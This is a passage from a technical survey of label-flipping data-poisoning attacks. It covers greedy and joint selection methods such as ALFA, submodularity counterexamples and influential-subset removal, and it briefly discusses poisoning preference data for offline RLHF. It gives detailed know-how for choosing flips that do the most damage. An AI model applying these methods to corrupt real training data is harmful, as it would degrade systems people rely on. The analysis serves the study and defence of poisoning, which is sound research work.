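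$$g_i=\phi\big(y_i,h^*(x_i)\big)-\phi\big(-y_i,h^*(x_i)\big).$$

The target is fixed, so the gain from flipping several labels is the sum of their individual gains. This additive objective is submodular, but no approximation guarantee is needed when every flip uses the same amount of the budget, because sorting the labels by gain finds the exact optimum. With the logistic loss, the gain simplifies to −y_i h*(x_i). The best attack then flips the labels that differ from the target's predictions, starting where those predictions are most confident.

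The objective doesn't include retraining. Mei and Zhu acknowledge in a footnote that the learner may not arrive at the target. The learner would choose another model if it fit the altered labels even better.

The test of the attack used 699 breast-cancer records with nine features. The target was the learned weights with one feature's weight reversed and the others unchanged. Flips had random costs between 1 and 10, and the attacker had a budget of 700, enough for about 127 flips of average cost. For both logistic regression and an SVM, the feature's weight moved toward the target much faster than under random flipping. The other weights kept their signs and changed by no more than 0.2. The surrogate objective worked well in this test, but one data set and one target are limited evidence.

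### Unequal costs weaken the guarantee

When flips have different costs, the label-flipping attack becomes a knapsack problem. Mei and Zhu repeatedly choose the flip with the highest gain per unit of cost, and claim this guarantees at least 1 − 1/√e, or about 39%, of the best possible gain. The rule as printed does not guarantee this. Suppose the budget is 100, one flip costs 1 and gains 2, and another costs 100 and gains 100. The rule takes the first flip because its ratio is higher, which leaves too little budget for the second, so it gains 2 when 100 was possible.

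A modified rule compares the greedy set with the best single flip that fits the budget and keeps whichever gains more. This version has the 39% guarantee. *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (2021) reports that both papers that originally stated the guarantee had flawed proofs. *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (2020) gives a correct proof.

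The missing comparison hardly matters in the breast-cancer experiment. When the total gain is the sum of the gains from each flip, choosing flips by gain per unit of budget falls short of the optimum by no more than the gain of the first flip that doesn't fit in the remaining budget. No flip in this experiment used more than 10 of the 700 units, so the result must have been close to the best value of the surrogate objective.

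### A coverage attack that flips no labels

Mei and Zhu's other attack does have overlapping effects, but it adds new training points instead of flipping existing labels. The attacker targets a 1-nearest-neighbour learner by adding points from a candidate pool, all labelled +, to change as many predictions as possible.

Each added point changes predictions from − to + in the region where it becomes the nearest neighbour. Since every added point has the same label, none undoes another's effect, and the total change is the size of the union of these regions. This is a coverage problem like the one with the discs, so the 63% guarantee applies when every point uses the same amount of the budget.

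On MNIST images of 1s and 7s, greedy selection chose 40 points, less than 1% of the training set. All of them were 7s that the attacker labelled as 1s, and they were spread loosely across the area that 7s occupy. They changed many more predictions than randomly chosen points from the same pool did.

Flipping labels against the same learner is an additive problem instead, because the regions of the existing training points don't overlap.

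### Retrained classifiers

None of these proofs covers the objective that Paudice and colleagues use, the validation loss after retraining. This objective is not submodular in the ten-point logistic regression example, because flipping the second of two interchangeable labels in the second group raised the validation loss more than flipping the first.

For that pair, the separate gains add up to 0.122 and the joint gain is 0.150. The submodularity ratio of the example is therefore at most 0.81, and the corresponding guarantee is at most 56%. Other combinations of flips could lower both. Calculating the ratio directly for a realistic training set would require comparing more combinations than an exhaustive search for the best flip set, so a useful guarantee would have to come from a proof about the learner.

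## Where one-flip-at-a-time selection loses damage

For some learners, greedy flipping can miss almost all of the damage that the best flip set would do, so no proof can guarantee that it comes close. An example with five training labels shows this.

Suppose a classifier divides its inputs into three fixed bins, A, B and C, and predicts the most common training label in each bin. A decision tree with fixed splits works the same way. All the training labels and true validation labels are +, so the clean classifier makes no errors.

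| Bin | Training labels | Validation points | Flips needed to change the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a1, a2, a3 | 10 | 2 |
| B | b | 2 | 1 |
| C | c | 2 | 1 |

With a budget of two flips, the attacker can choose from ten pairs of labels:

| Labels flipped | Bins that now predict − | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| a1 and a2, a1 and a3, or a2 and a3 | A | 10 |
| a1 and b, a2 and b, or a3 and b | B | 2 |
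| a1 and c, a2 and c, or a3 and c | C | 2 |
| b and c | B and C | 4 |

In the first round of greedy flipping, flipping b or c would add two errors, while flipping any one label in A would add none. The attack therefore uses its two flips on b and c, which causes 4 errors when 10 were possible. This is worse than flipping a random pair, which causes 4.6 errors on average.

### Complementary flips and best sets that are not nested

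The gap between greedy flipping and the best set depends on the budget:

| Budget | Greedy flip set | Errors | Best flip set | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | 2 | b or c | 2 |
| 2 | b, c | 4 | two labels in A | 10 |
| 3 | b, c, one label in A | 4 | two labels in A, and b or c | 12 |
| 4 | b, c, two labels in A | 14 | the same | 14 |

Flips in A are complementary. One flip alone causes no errors, but two together cause 10. Greedy flipping scores each flip by its immediate effect, so the first flip in A scores zero.

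The greedy search misses the 10 errors available in bin A because flipping b and c gives small immediate gains and uses up the budget. Complementary flips alone would not cause this. Without bins B and C, the three labels in A would tie at zero, the attack would flip one of them anyway, and in the second round it would find that another flip causes 10 errors.

The best set of flips for one budget also need not be part of the best set for a larger one. The best single flip is b or c, but neither belongs to the best pair. Each greedy set contains the previous one because the attack never undoes a flip. Letting it swap one flip at a time would not help here, since replacing b with a label in A lowers the number of errors from 4 to 2.

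With a budget of four, greedy flipping causes as many errors as the best set of flips, but only if it continues past the third round, in which no flip adds an error. An attacker who stops there causes 4 errors out of a possible 14.

### The same failure in a linear SVM

With a linear SVM and the hinge loss, average loss doesn't solve the problem, although it often separates flips that tie on error.

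Give each bin its own feature, equal to 1 for inputs in that bin and 0 for all others, and train an SVM without a constant term. Each weight then depends only on the labels in its own bin. After one flip in A, training chooses the weight w_A that minimises

$$\frac15\Big[2\max(0,\,1-w_A)+\max(0,\,1+w_A)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}w_A^2.$$

Between −1 and 1, the slope of this expression is λw_A − 1/5, which is negative throughout if λ is below 1/5. Above 1, the slope is positive. The minimum therefore stays at w_A = 1 after the first flip. A second flip moves it to −1.

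The weights for B and C also equal 1 or −1, depending on their labels. Each correct validation point then has a hinge loss of 0 and each wrong one a loss of 2, so the total loss is always twice the number of errors. The first flip in A changes neither the loss nor the number of errors. Paudice et al. score flips by average validation loss, so their attack would also choose b and c if training reached the minimum.

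### How small the greedy share can be

Bin A could have any number M of validation points instead of 10. With a budget of two, greedy flipping would still choose b and c and cause 4 errors, while the best pair would cause M. If M = 396, there are 400 validation points, so greedy flipping raises the error from 0 to 1% and the best pair raises it to 99%.

Greedy flipping therefore can't guarantee a fixed share of the optimal damage on every data set, even against a linear SVM. The guarantee that greedy search reaches at least 63% of the optimum doesn't apply because the objective isn't submodular. Two flips in A add no errors separately but add M errors together, so the submodularity ratio is 0.

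The extreme case requires validation data that look very different from the training data. Bin A has 60% of the training labels but 99% of the validation points. If its share of both were 60%, it would have 6 validation points, and greedy flipping would cause 4 of the 6 possible errors, which is still a loss of a third.

Larger bins cause a different problem. If every bin had five + labels, changing a prediction would take three flips, and no choice in the first two rounds would affect the error. The attack would depend entirely on its tie-breaking rule, and a random rule could spread the first two flips over different bins.

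### Changing the score

Suppose each bin predicts its fraction of + labels instead of its most common label. The first flip in A lowers the prediction from 1 to 2/3, so the attacker can see an effect. Whether greedy flipping continues in A depends on the loss. The true value is 1 for every validation point, so a prediction of q has a squared loss of (1 − q)² and an absolute loss of 1 − q.

| Flips in A | Prediction in A | Total squared loss in A | Total absolute loss in A |
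|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4.44 | 6.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Flipping b or c adds 2 under either loss. With squared loss, greedy flipping therefore still starts with b and c, for a total of 4, although two flips in A would give 4.44. With three flips, greedy flipping reaches 5.11, while flipping all of A gives 10. Squared loss grows faster than the change in the prediction, so greedy flipping undervalues the first flip in a complementary group.

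With absolute loss, flipping a label in A always adds 3.33 to the objective. The objective is additive, so greedy flipping maximises it exactly, and its first two flips are in A.

This doesn't make absolute loss the better score for every budget. If the attacker really wants errors, with each fraction rounded to the nearer class, the results are:

| Budget | Greedy on squared loss | Greedy on absolute loss | Most errors possible |
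|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | 14 |

The third flip in A still increases absolute loss, even though the first two have already made all 10 predictions wrong. Running both searches and keeping the better set would find the optimum at every budget except three.

### An exact solution for the bins

For the original classifier, which predicts the most common label in each bin, the best flip set is easy to find. Flipping labels in a bin helps the attacker only if there are enough flips to change the bin's prediction. Choosing which bins to change is a knapsack problem, in which each bin requires a certain number of flips and adds a certain number of errors. Bin A requires 2 flips and adds 10 errors, while B and C each require 1 flip and add 2 errors.

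Dynamic programming solves it by considering the bins one at a time. Let V_j(q) be the most errors possible with q flips in the first j bins. If bin j costs c_j and is worth v_j, the attacker either leaves it alone or pays for it:

$$V_j(q)=\max\big\{V_{j-1}(q),\ V_{j-1}(q-c_j)+v_j\big\}.$$

The second option is available only when q is at least c_j. Filling in the values row by row gives the optimum for every budget at once:

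| Bins considered | 0 flips | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A and B | 0 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 14 |

The method also works when the bins have mixed labels. If a bin has s more + labels than − labels and ties go to +, changing its prediction takes s/2 + 1 flips, rounded down. The bin's value is the number of correct predictions that become wrong minus the number of wrong predictions that become correct. The attacker ignores any bin with a negative value.

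The flip counts here are small whole numbers, so the method is fast. With 1,000 bins and a budget of 1,500 flips, the table has about 1.5 million entries, which a computer can fill in almost instantly.

The shortcut requires each validation point to belong to one bin and each training label to affect only its own bin. If the learner chose the bins using the labels, as ordinary decision trees do, a flip could move the boundaries between bins.

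Greedy flipping can thus fail badly on a problem with a fast exact solution, yet it has a guarantee on the 3-nearest-neighbour construction, which is NP-hard, so the difficulty of a problem doesn't determine how well greedy search does on it.

### The same failure when removing training points

Statisticians study the closely related problem of finding the k training points whose removal would change a model's result the most. Greedy selection removes the point with the largest effect, refits the model and repeats.

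We fit a line through the origin, y = βx, to four data points by least squares. Its slope is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², which is 10/10 = 1.

| Point | x | y | Slope after removing only this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Q | 2 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| R | 2 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| S | 1 | −5 | 1.67 |

Suppose the aim is to lower the slope as far as possible by removing two points. Greedy selection removes P first and then Q or R, which leaves a slope of 0.1. Removing Q and R instead gives a slope of −0.5, so greedy selection misses a change of sign.

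Q and R are identical, so after one is gone the other still holds the line in place. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, call this amplification. They prove that removing c copies of a point from a least-squares regression has

$$\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. Here h is the point's leverage, which measures how strongly its own y value affects the fit at that point. In the example, h is 4/10 for Q and R, so removing both has six times the effect of removing one, a fall of 1.5 compared with 0.25. As h approaches 1/c, the ratio grows without limit.

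For two copies, the ratio is always above 2, so the second removal has more effect than the first. The objective is therefore not submodular, and the 63% guarantee doesn't apply to removals either.

*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) illustrates the problem with an example in which three of five points are to be removed. The best set is the three leftmost points, whose removal makes the fitted line flat. Greedy selection can't find this set because it first removes the point with the largest individual effect, which isn't one of the three.

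They distinguish two features of such cases. Joint influence means that a set's effect is larger than the sum of its members' individual effects. Masking means that a member of the best set of size k isn't among the k points with the largest individual effects. All the labels in bin A are masked when the budget is two, because b and c both rank above them. In the five-point example, at most two of the three best points can be masked, because only two other points could rank above them.

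### Finding the best removals exactly

The removal problem also has a fast exact solution in this setting. Let r be a point's residual, its y value minus the fitted value. Konrad and Kuschnig show that removing a set of points lowers the slope by

$$\frac{\text{sum of } x r \text{ over the removed points}}{\text{sum of } x^2 \text{ over the remaining points}}.$$

The ratio isn't additive, even though its numerator and denominator are. Removing Q and R raises the numerator from 1.5 to 3 and lowers the denominator from 6 to 2.

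To find the largest ratio, Konrad and Kuschnig use a method from 1967 that turns the problem into repeated sorting. They start with a guess η for the best ratio, score each point by xr + ηx², take the k highest and calculate the ratio for that set. This becomes the next guess, and they stop when the set no longer changes. In the four-point example:

1. With η = 0, P scores 3 and Q and R score 1.5 each. The top two are P and either Q or R, with a ratio of 0.9.
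2. With η = 0.9, P scores 3.9 and Q and R score 5.1 each. The top two are Q and R, with a ratio of 1.5.
3. With η = 1.5, Q and R are still on top, so the search ends.

The second term in the score accounts for shrinking the denominator, which the initial ranking leaves out. Choosing 100,000 points from a million took less than 0.2 seconds, and every run in the main timing tests finished within six rounds. The method applies to a single coefficient in a least-squares regression, including one adjusted for other variables, and to predictions that depend linearly on it. Other models generally don't give such a simple ratio.

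### When refitting repairs the problem

Interactions can also make removing a set of points less effective than removing just one of them, which Hu's group call cancellation. Two points may each raise a prediction when removed alone, while removing both raises it less than removing the better one. One-shot ranking would select both. Greedy selection refits the model after the first removal and leaves the second point in, because removing it would now lower the prediction.

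Hu and colleagues prove that, in a cancellation case, greedy selection finds the best set of at most two points if the most influential single point belongs to that set. Their theorem covers one test input in a linear regression where all but two training labels lie exactly on the true line. They prove no such result for larger sets. The condition on the first point is essential, and amplification can violate it, as happens with P in the four-point example.

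Flips can also cancel each other, as flips of the two copies of (3, 0) did in the preference-data example. Recomputing after the first flip avoided the mistake there too.

On real data, re-ranking the points after each removal worked better than ranking them once at every set size Hu's group tested. They used linear regression on concrete strength, logistic regression on waveforms and a small neural network on handwritten digits. For the network, they estimated the effects of removals instead of retraining for every candidate. On a synthetic data set with two clusters of 50 points on opposite sides of the true relationship, the two methods performed similarly up to 50 removals. Beyond that, re-ranking did clearly better because the single ranking didn't account for the effect of removing the first cluster.

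These tests show that greedy selection improves on ranking. They don't show how close it comes to the best set.

### How far greedy removal falls short on real data

Konrad and Kuschnig could measure the remaining gap because they had the exact answers. They first checked their method against exhaustive search on simulated data sets of up to 50 points, removing up to three points. Their method found the optimum in every simulation, with more than 10,000 run per design, while greedy selection sometimes missed it.

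They then examined seven randomised trials of small loans, looking for the removals that would most raise or lower the estimated effect of the loans. In the trial from Mongolia, greedy selection came close to the largest possible increase, even as the points it chose differed more and more from the best set. It did much worse for decreases. At one set size the best set changed abruptly, and greedy selection couldn't switch to it because it had already removed other points. The gap between the greedy result and the largest possible decrease then grew with the number of removals.

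That was the clearest failure. In the other trials and in 30 benchmark data sets, greedy selection usually came close to the optimal value but often chose different points. Most changes that broke the nesting were short-lived.

An attacker cares mainly about the amount of damage, so these results are fairly favourable to greedy selection. The difference between the sets of flips matters more to a defender who wants to know which training examples to inspect.

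Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, tested whether removing at most 1% of the data could reverse the sign of a regression coefficient. On three synthetic and three real data sets where this was possible, greedy selection with exact recalculation was the only method that succeeded every time.

One synthetic data set had 1,000 points with a downward trend and a distant cluster of 10 points that made the overall trend upward. Ranking points by their individual effects chose a mixture from both groups and failed to reverse the slope. Greedy selection removed only the 10 points in the cluster. In a data set of 65,539 measurements of gene activity, greedy selection reversed the sign by removing 172 points, while the rankings failed even after removing 656.

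The members of these clusters mask each other, as Q and R do, but greedy selection still succeeded. Masking makes it fail only if the search uses up the budget on other points first. Huang and colleagues could make greedy selection with exact recalculation fail only on artificial data designed for that purpose. Their test is also easier than finding the best set, because any set that reverses the sign counts as a success. A method can pass it without finding the largest possible change, as greedy selection did in Mongolia.

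### Differences between removals and flips

If the first greedy choice belongs to no best set, greedy selection can't find a best set. This is true for any objective, whether the attacker removes points or flips labels, and it happens with flips in the three-bin example.

The effects of label changes on the slope add up, so the amplification formula for removals does not apply to them. That formula depends on the sum of x² over the remaining points, which shrinks when points are removed. This is why Q and R amplify each other's effect when removed in the four-point example. A label change leaves every x in place, so lowering Q's y value by 1 lowers the slope by 2/10 = 0.2, whatever happens to the other y values.

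The same holds for least-squares regression with any number of features. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, write the prediction for a test input x as

$$\hat y = z\cdot y,\qquad z=x^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top},$$

where X holds the training features and y the training labels. As with kernel regression, z doesn't contain the labels, so sorting finds the best flips for one test input.

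Meyer and colleagues measured the share of predictions that an attacker could reverse by changing 1% of the training labels. It was 49.3% on income records from Wisconsin, 38.7% on mortgage applications and 15.6% on images of 1s and 7s. The attacker could choose a different set of labels to flip for each test input.

Interactions between flips also come from other sources, such as counting errors over many test inputs or the nonlinear response of logistic regression to its labels. These interactions can make greedy search choose a worse set of flips, just as points that amplify each other can, but we can't determine from the loan trials and benchmark data sets how often this happens or how much damage greedy search misses as a result.

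## Choosing the flips jointly

An attacker can avoid committing to a bad first flip by choosing all the flips together. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's ALFA (adversarial label flips attack) does this against SVMs. It replaces the bilevel problem with a single minimisation that takes only a few training runs, but solving this easier problem doesn't always give the most harmful flip set.

### The ALFA objective

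ALFA looks for altered labels that the clean classifier fits badly but some new classifier fits well. A learner trained on those labels will learn the new classifier. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert expect that classifier to have a high loss on the original labels, and therefore on test data.

To search over flip sets, the attack duplicates every training example and gives the copy the opposite label. A selection weight q_i then chooses between the two versions of example i, with 0 for the original and 1 for the flipped copy. Let ξ_i be the clean classifier's hinge loss on the example and ε_i the new classifier's, each with a superscript for the label used. ALFA minimises

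$$\frac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-q_i)\big(\varepsilon_i^{\text{keep}}-\xi_i^{\text{keep}}\big)+q_i\big(\varepsilon_i^{\text{flip}}-\xi_i^{\text{flip}}\big)\Big]$$

over the new classifier's weights w and the selection weights q, which may add up to at most p. When every q_i is 0 or 1, the sum is the new classifier's loss on the altered labels minus the clean classifier's loss on the same labels.

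If each q_i had to be 0 or 1, this would be an integer program, so ALFA allows any value from 0 to 1 and rounds at the end.

### Alternating between two easier problems

The relaxed problem is still hard to solve exactly, because the objective multiplies q by losses that depend on w. But it is easy to optimise one of them while holding the other fixed, so ALFA alternates:

1. With the new classifier fixed, all the losses are known numbers and the objective is linear in q. A linear program finds the best selection weights.
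2. With q fixed, finding the best w is ordinary SVM training on weighted examples, which is a quadratic program.

Neither step of the alternation can raise the objective. The method usually converges within 5 to 10 rounds, each with one training run. By comparison, greedy flipping takes 5,810 training runs to choose 20 flips among 300 labels.

If every flip uses the same amount of the budget, solving the linear program amounts to sorting the labels by how much flipping each one lowers the objective. An example with two training points shows how this differs from ranking labels with the clean model. A positive score means the classifier predicts the original label correctly.

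| Clean score | New score | Contribution if kept | Contribution if flipped | Reduction from flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.5 − 4 = −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 2.5 − 0 = 2.5 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 5.5 |

Furthest-first would flip the first point before the second. ALFA chooses the second because the other flips have already moved the boundary past it, so flipping it reinforces them. ALFA can also drop the first point from the set of flips, whereas greedy search never undoes a flip.

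ALFA starts by setting all the new classifier's losses to zero. The first linear program then selects the points that the clean classifier gets right by the widest margin, which is the furthest-first set. Later rounds revise that set.

After the last round, the attack sorts the selection weights and flips the labels with the highest ones until it reaches the budget. (The 2012 pseudocode adds up the weights instead of the costs when it checks the budget. With equal costs, it would flip every label.)

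### What ALFA gives up

ALFA's largest compromise is its objective, which contains no validation data and doesn't measure the new classifier's errors on clean labels. With a very flexible kernel, a classifier can fit each flipped label by putting a small pocket of the wrong class around that point, and still classify everything nearby correctly. The penalty on w discourages such pockets by favouring flips that a simple boundary can fit. A simple boundary that fits a group of flipped labels will usually misclassify nearby inputs too, but not always, so the flips with the best ALFA objective value may not cause the highest error.

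The alternation may also stop at a local solution, where changing either q or w alone doesn't help but changing both would. ALFA always starts from the furthest-first set, so running it again gives the same result. An attacker could start it from several other flip sets and keep the result with the highest validation error.

Rounding the weights to 0 or 1 loses much less. If every flip costs 1 and the budget is a whole number, the linear program has a solution in which every weight is already 0 or 1. With unequal costs, it has a solution with at most one fractional weight, as in a knapsack problem where the last item can be cut to fit.

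### Results on artificial data

On artificial data, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared ALFA with random flipping and the two distance rules. Each attack flipped 20 of the 100 training labels.

| Pattern and classifier | No flips | Random | Nearest-first | Furthest-first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, linear SVM | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Straight line, RBF kernel | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
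| Parabola, linear SVM | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Parabola, RBF kernel | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

Nearest-first is about as weak as random flipping in three of the four rows. The researchers attribute this to the SVM's tolerance of errors near the boundary.

ALFA starts from roughly the furthest-first set, so the difference between the last two columns shows how much its later rounds add. With the RBF kernel, furthest-first produces 80% of ALFA's increase in error on the straight-line pattern but only 22% on the parabola.

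With a linear SVM on the straight-line pattern, flipping 20% of the labels raises the error by 20 percentage points, about what we would expect if the classifier learned the flipped labels and was wrong only near them. With an RBF kernel on the parabola, the error rises by almost 36 points, so the errors extend well beyond the flipped examples.

### Results on ten real data sets

On the ten real data sets, the researchers used training sets of 100, 200 and 300 examples, which gives 30 combinations for each kernel. They again measured the share of labels flipped before the error reached 50%.

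With the RBF kernel, ALFA needed the fewest flips in all 30 combinations. The gap was often large. On dna with 200 training examples, ALFA had to flip 17.0% of the labels, compared with 31.6% for furthest-first and 40.9% for random flipping.

With a linear SVM, ALFA needed the fewest flips in 14 combinations, furthest-first in 12 and random flipping in two, and ALFA tied with furthest-first in the other two. On satimage with 300 examples, ALFA had to flip 22.3% of the labels and furthest-first 30.6%. On connect-4, ALFA needed more flips than furthest-first, 25.2% compared with 21.4%. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert conclude that ALFA flips fewer labels than the other strategies with both kernels, but their results support this only for the RBF kernel.

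Some of the RBF classifiers were also weak to begin with. On covtype with 100 training examples, ALFA needed an average of only 1.4 flips to reach 50% error. Judging by the plots for 200 examples, the error on this data set was already above 35% without any flips. The share of labels ALFA had to flip grew with the training set. On acoustic, it rose from 2.9% of 100 labels to 7.8% of 300, so results from such small training sets probably overstate the danger to larger ones.

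These experiments compare joint selection with rules that rank the labels once. They don't include greedy flipping with retraining, which would have taken 3,810 training runs to choose 20 flips among 200 labels.

### Is an error of 50% the worst outcome?

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert treat error rates above 50% as a weakness of furthest-first, because a user could reverse the classifier's predictions. This conflicts with their own problem statement, where the attacker maximises the loss on test data. By that standard, a 60% error rate is a better result for the attacker than 50%. A user can benefit from reversing the predictions only after noticing that the classifier does worse than guessing, and someone with enough trusted data to notice that could reject the classifier instead.

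An attacker who wants exactly 50% can stop flipping once the error reaches 50%, so overshooting isn't a reason to reject furthest-first. It is fairer to compare methods by how many flips they need to get to 50%.

The 50% standard also depends on the balanced test sets. If 90% of e-mails are legitimate, a filter that lets everything through has an error of 10%, so a filter with an error of 30% is worse than no filter.

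### Three later methods

In 2015, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues compared ALFA with three other attacks on SVMs. One is based on a continuous relaxation, which lets each label take any value in a fixed range. The attack moves all the labels along the gradient of its objective and retrains the SVM after each step. At regular intervals, it flips the labels that have moved furthest from their original values, starting with one label and adding one each time until it reaches p. It chooses the whole set again each time, so an earlier flip can drop out.

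The attack calculates the gradient by assuming that a tiny change in the labels leaves each training example where it is relative to the margin. Larger steps can violate this assumption, so the attack retrains after each step. The attack's objective is the SVM's penalty on large weights plus the loss on the original training labels, so a flip set can score well by making the weights larger without causing errors. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a related gradient attack from 2017 that worked against linear models even when the attacker could not inspect them.

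The tilting attack starts from the 2011 heuristic, which generates flip sets using random boundaries. Instead of keeping the set that causes the highest error, it keeps the one that turns the boundary furthest. If w and w′ are the weights before and after the flips, the angle θ between them satisfies

$$\cos\theta=\frac{w\cdot w'}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert w'\rVert}.$$

If inputs were spread evenly in every direction around the origin, two boundaries through the origin would disagree on a fraction θ/180° of them. Real data are not spread this way, and a boundary can also shift without turning, so the angle is only a rough guide to the error. (The paper's formula maximises the cosine, which would select the smallest turn. The attack needs to minimise it.)

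The correlated clusters attack searches over several partial flip sets, called clusters. It starts with clusters of one random flip each and tests a random sample of changes to each cluster, retraining the SVM for each test. Then it repeatedly makes the best change it has found, adds the result as a new cluster, and discards the worst cluster. A change can undo an earlier flip, and if a cluster exceeds the budget, the attack undoes the flip that is best to undo. It scores each cluster by the error on the training examples with their original labels.

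### Which method did best

In the tests on artificial data, the attacks flipped 20 of 200 training labels. The correlated clusters attack caused the highest error with a linear SVM on data that a straight line could separate, and with an RBF kernel on data that a parabola could separate. With the RBF kernel, it raised the error from 2.5% to 21.75%. The continuous-label and tilting attacks beat ALFA on the straight-line data but not on the parabola data.

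The other tests used 500 examples from each of five real data sets. With 20% of the labels flipped, all four methods pushed the error close to 50%, while random flipping and the distance rules barely reached 30%. As in 2012, furthest-first was much more competitive when the SVM was linear.

| Method | Training runs | Where it did well |
|---|---|---|
| ALFA | Usually 5 to 10 | Close to the best on acoustic and ijcnn1 |
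| Continuous labels | One per gradient step, at least p | Better than ALFA on the straight-line data |
| Tilting | One per random boundary | Better than ALFA on the straight-line data, close to the best on acoustic and ijcnn1 |
| Correlated clusters | About p per new cluster, at least p² in total | Best overall, with errors of almost 50% on dna and seismic with an RBF kernel |

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues say that correlated clusters took significantly more computing time, but they give no figures. To choose 20 flips among 200 labels, the method needs at least 400 training runs, which could still be fewer than the 3,810 runs for greedy flipping.

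The most successful method was the most similar to greedy flipping. It changes one label at a time and retrains to measure the effect, but it keeps several candidate sets of flips and can undo earlier flips. This suggests that measuring the effect of flips by retraining may matter more than choosing them all at once.

### Comparisons with retrained greedy flipping

There seems to be no published comparison of greedy flipping with retraining against ALFA or the three later SVM attacks. The 2012 and 2015 papers appeared before Paudice and colleagues published their greedy attack. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert call greedy flipping ineffective, but they mean a version that relies only on the current classifier and ignores how it will change after each flip. Their objection does not apply to greedy flipping with retraining.

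In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) tested a defence against ALFA, tilting and the greedy attack of Paudice's group, but they did not rank the attacks.

The closest comparison comes from *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2019), which studies a different learner, label propagation. Label propagation spreads labels from a few labelled examples to many similar unlabelled ones. Its predictions are the signs of Ky, where y holds the known labels and K is a matrix that depends only on the features. A greedy search can therefore calculate the exact effect of each flip without retraining.

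Their joint method gives each label a probability of being flipped and adjusts all the probabilities together to raise the expected damage. Two complementary flips can both gain probability because some randomly drawn flip sets contain both. At the end, the attack flips the labels with the highest probabilities.

Liu and colleagues call greedy search myopic and report that their joint method works "much better". But their greedy search counts errors, while the joint method replaces the sign with a smooth function that registers smaller effects. Some of the joint method's advantage may therefore come from the smoother score rather than from choosing the flips jointly. Running greedy search with the same smooth score would separate these two effects.

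Small budgets would also allow an exact check. In one of their tests, on MNIST digits with 50 labelled examples, flipping two labels raised the error to about 50%, and there are only 1,225 pairs to try.

ALFA did poorly in a later study, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), which adapted it to add mislabelled examples to the Enron spam data and restricted it to examples that would pass a filter. Adding examples equal to 3% of the training set raised test error by only 2%. The paper concludes that changing labels alone gives an attacker little power compared with changing features as well. The small budget and the filter make this weak evidence about ordinary label flipping.

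### A joint search for preference data

When each flip shifts the training gradient by a fixed vector, as in the simplified preference model, the attacker needs flips whose shifts v_i add up to a target t. The joint method in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* turns this into a search over a lattice, the set of all sums of given vectors with whole-number coefficients. Fast methods can find a lattice point near a target, though not always the nearest one.

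An ordinary lattice search could give a shift a coefficient of 2, but nobody can flip the same label twice. The attack therefore adds a penalty and looks for whole numbers z_i that make

$$\Big\lVert\sum_i z_iv_i-t\Big\rVert^2+M^2\sum_i z_i^2$$

small. Each flip adds M² to the total, while a coefficient of 2 adds 4M². If all the coefficients are 0 or 1, the second term also favours sets with fewer flips.

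The constant M needs careful tuning. If it is too small, the search can return coefficients that don't correspond to flips, and if it is too large, flipping nothing gives the lowest total. In tests on the Stanford Human Preferences data, the attack's success depended sharply on M.

### Repairing a greedy search

An attacker can also use greedy flipping with added steps that repair some of its mistakes. The table gives the number of training runs for each repair with 100 labels and 20 flips. Greedy flipping alone takes 1,810 runs.

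| Repair | Training runs | Mistake it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| One full pass of swaps | 1,600 | An early flip that later flips make redundant |
| Choosing flips in pairs | 4,950 for the first pair, 41,115 for all ten | Missing two flips that do little damage separately |
| Keeping the five best partial sets | Up to about 8,650 | Rejecting a flip that was nearly the best in an early round |
| Ten restarts with random first flips | 17,100 | A bad first flip or an unlucky tie |

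Starting from the greedy set, the attacker can try swaps, each of which replaces a chosen flip with an unchosen one. With 20 chosen and 80 unchosen labels, there are 20 × 80 = 1,600 possible swaps. The attacker makes the swap that raises the validation loss most, then repeats until no swap raises it. The final set's validation loss is at least as high as the greedy set's, so any guarantee for greedy flipping on the validation data still holds.

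In the six-edge graph from the coverage example, greedy selection takes the centre first and covers five edges with three vertices. If the other two choices are middle vertices, swapping the centre for the third middle vertex covers all six. But leaves tie with middle vertices after the first choice, so greedy selection might take two leaves instead. No single swap would then cover more than five edges, and to reach six the attacker would also have to accept swaps that leave the score unchanged.

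Choosing flips in pairs finds complementary flips that swaps can miss. In the three-bin example, no swap improves the greedy set, but a search over pairs finds the two flips that cause 10 errors. Searching over pairs doesn't help when the damage requires three flips together, and a search over triples would have 161,700 options for the first three flips. A search over pairs can also end with a worse set than ordinary greedy flipping, so the attacker should run both and keep the better result.

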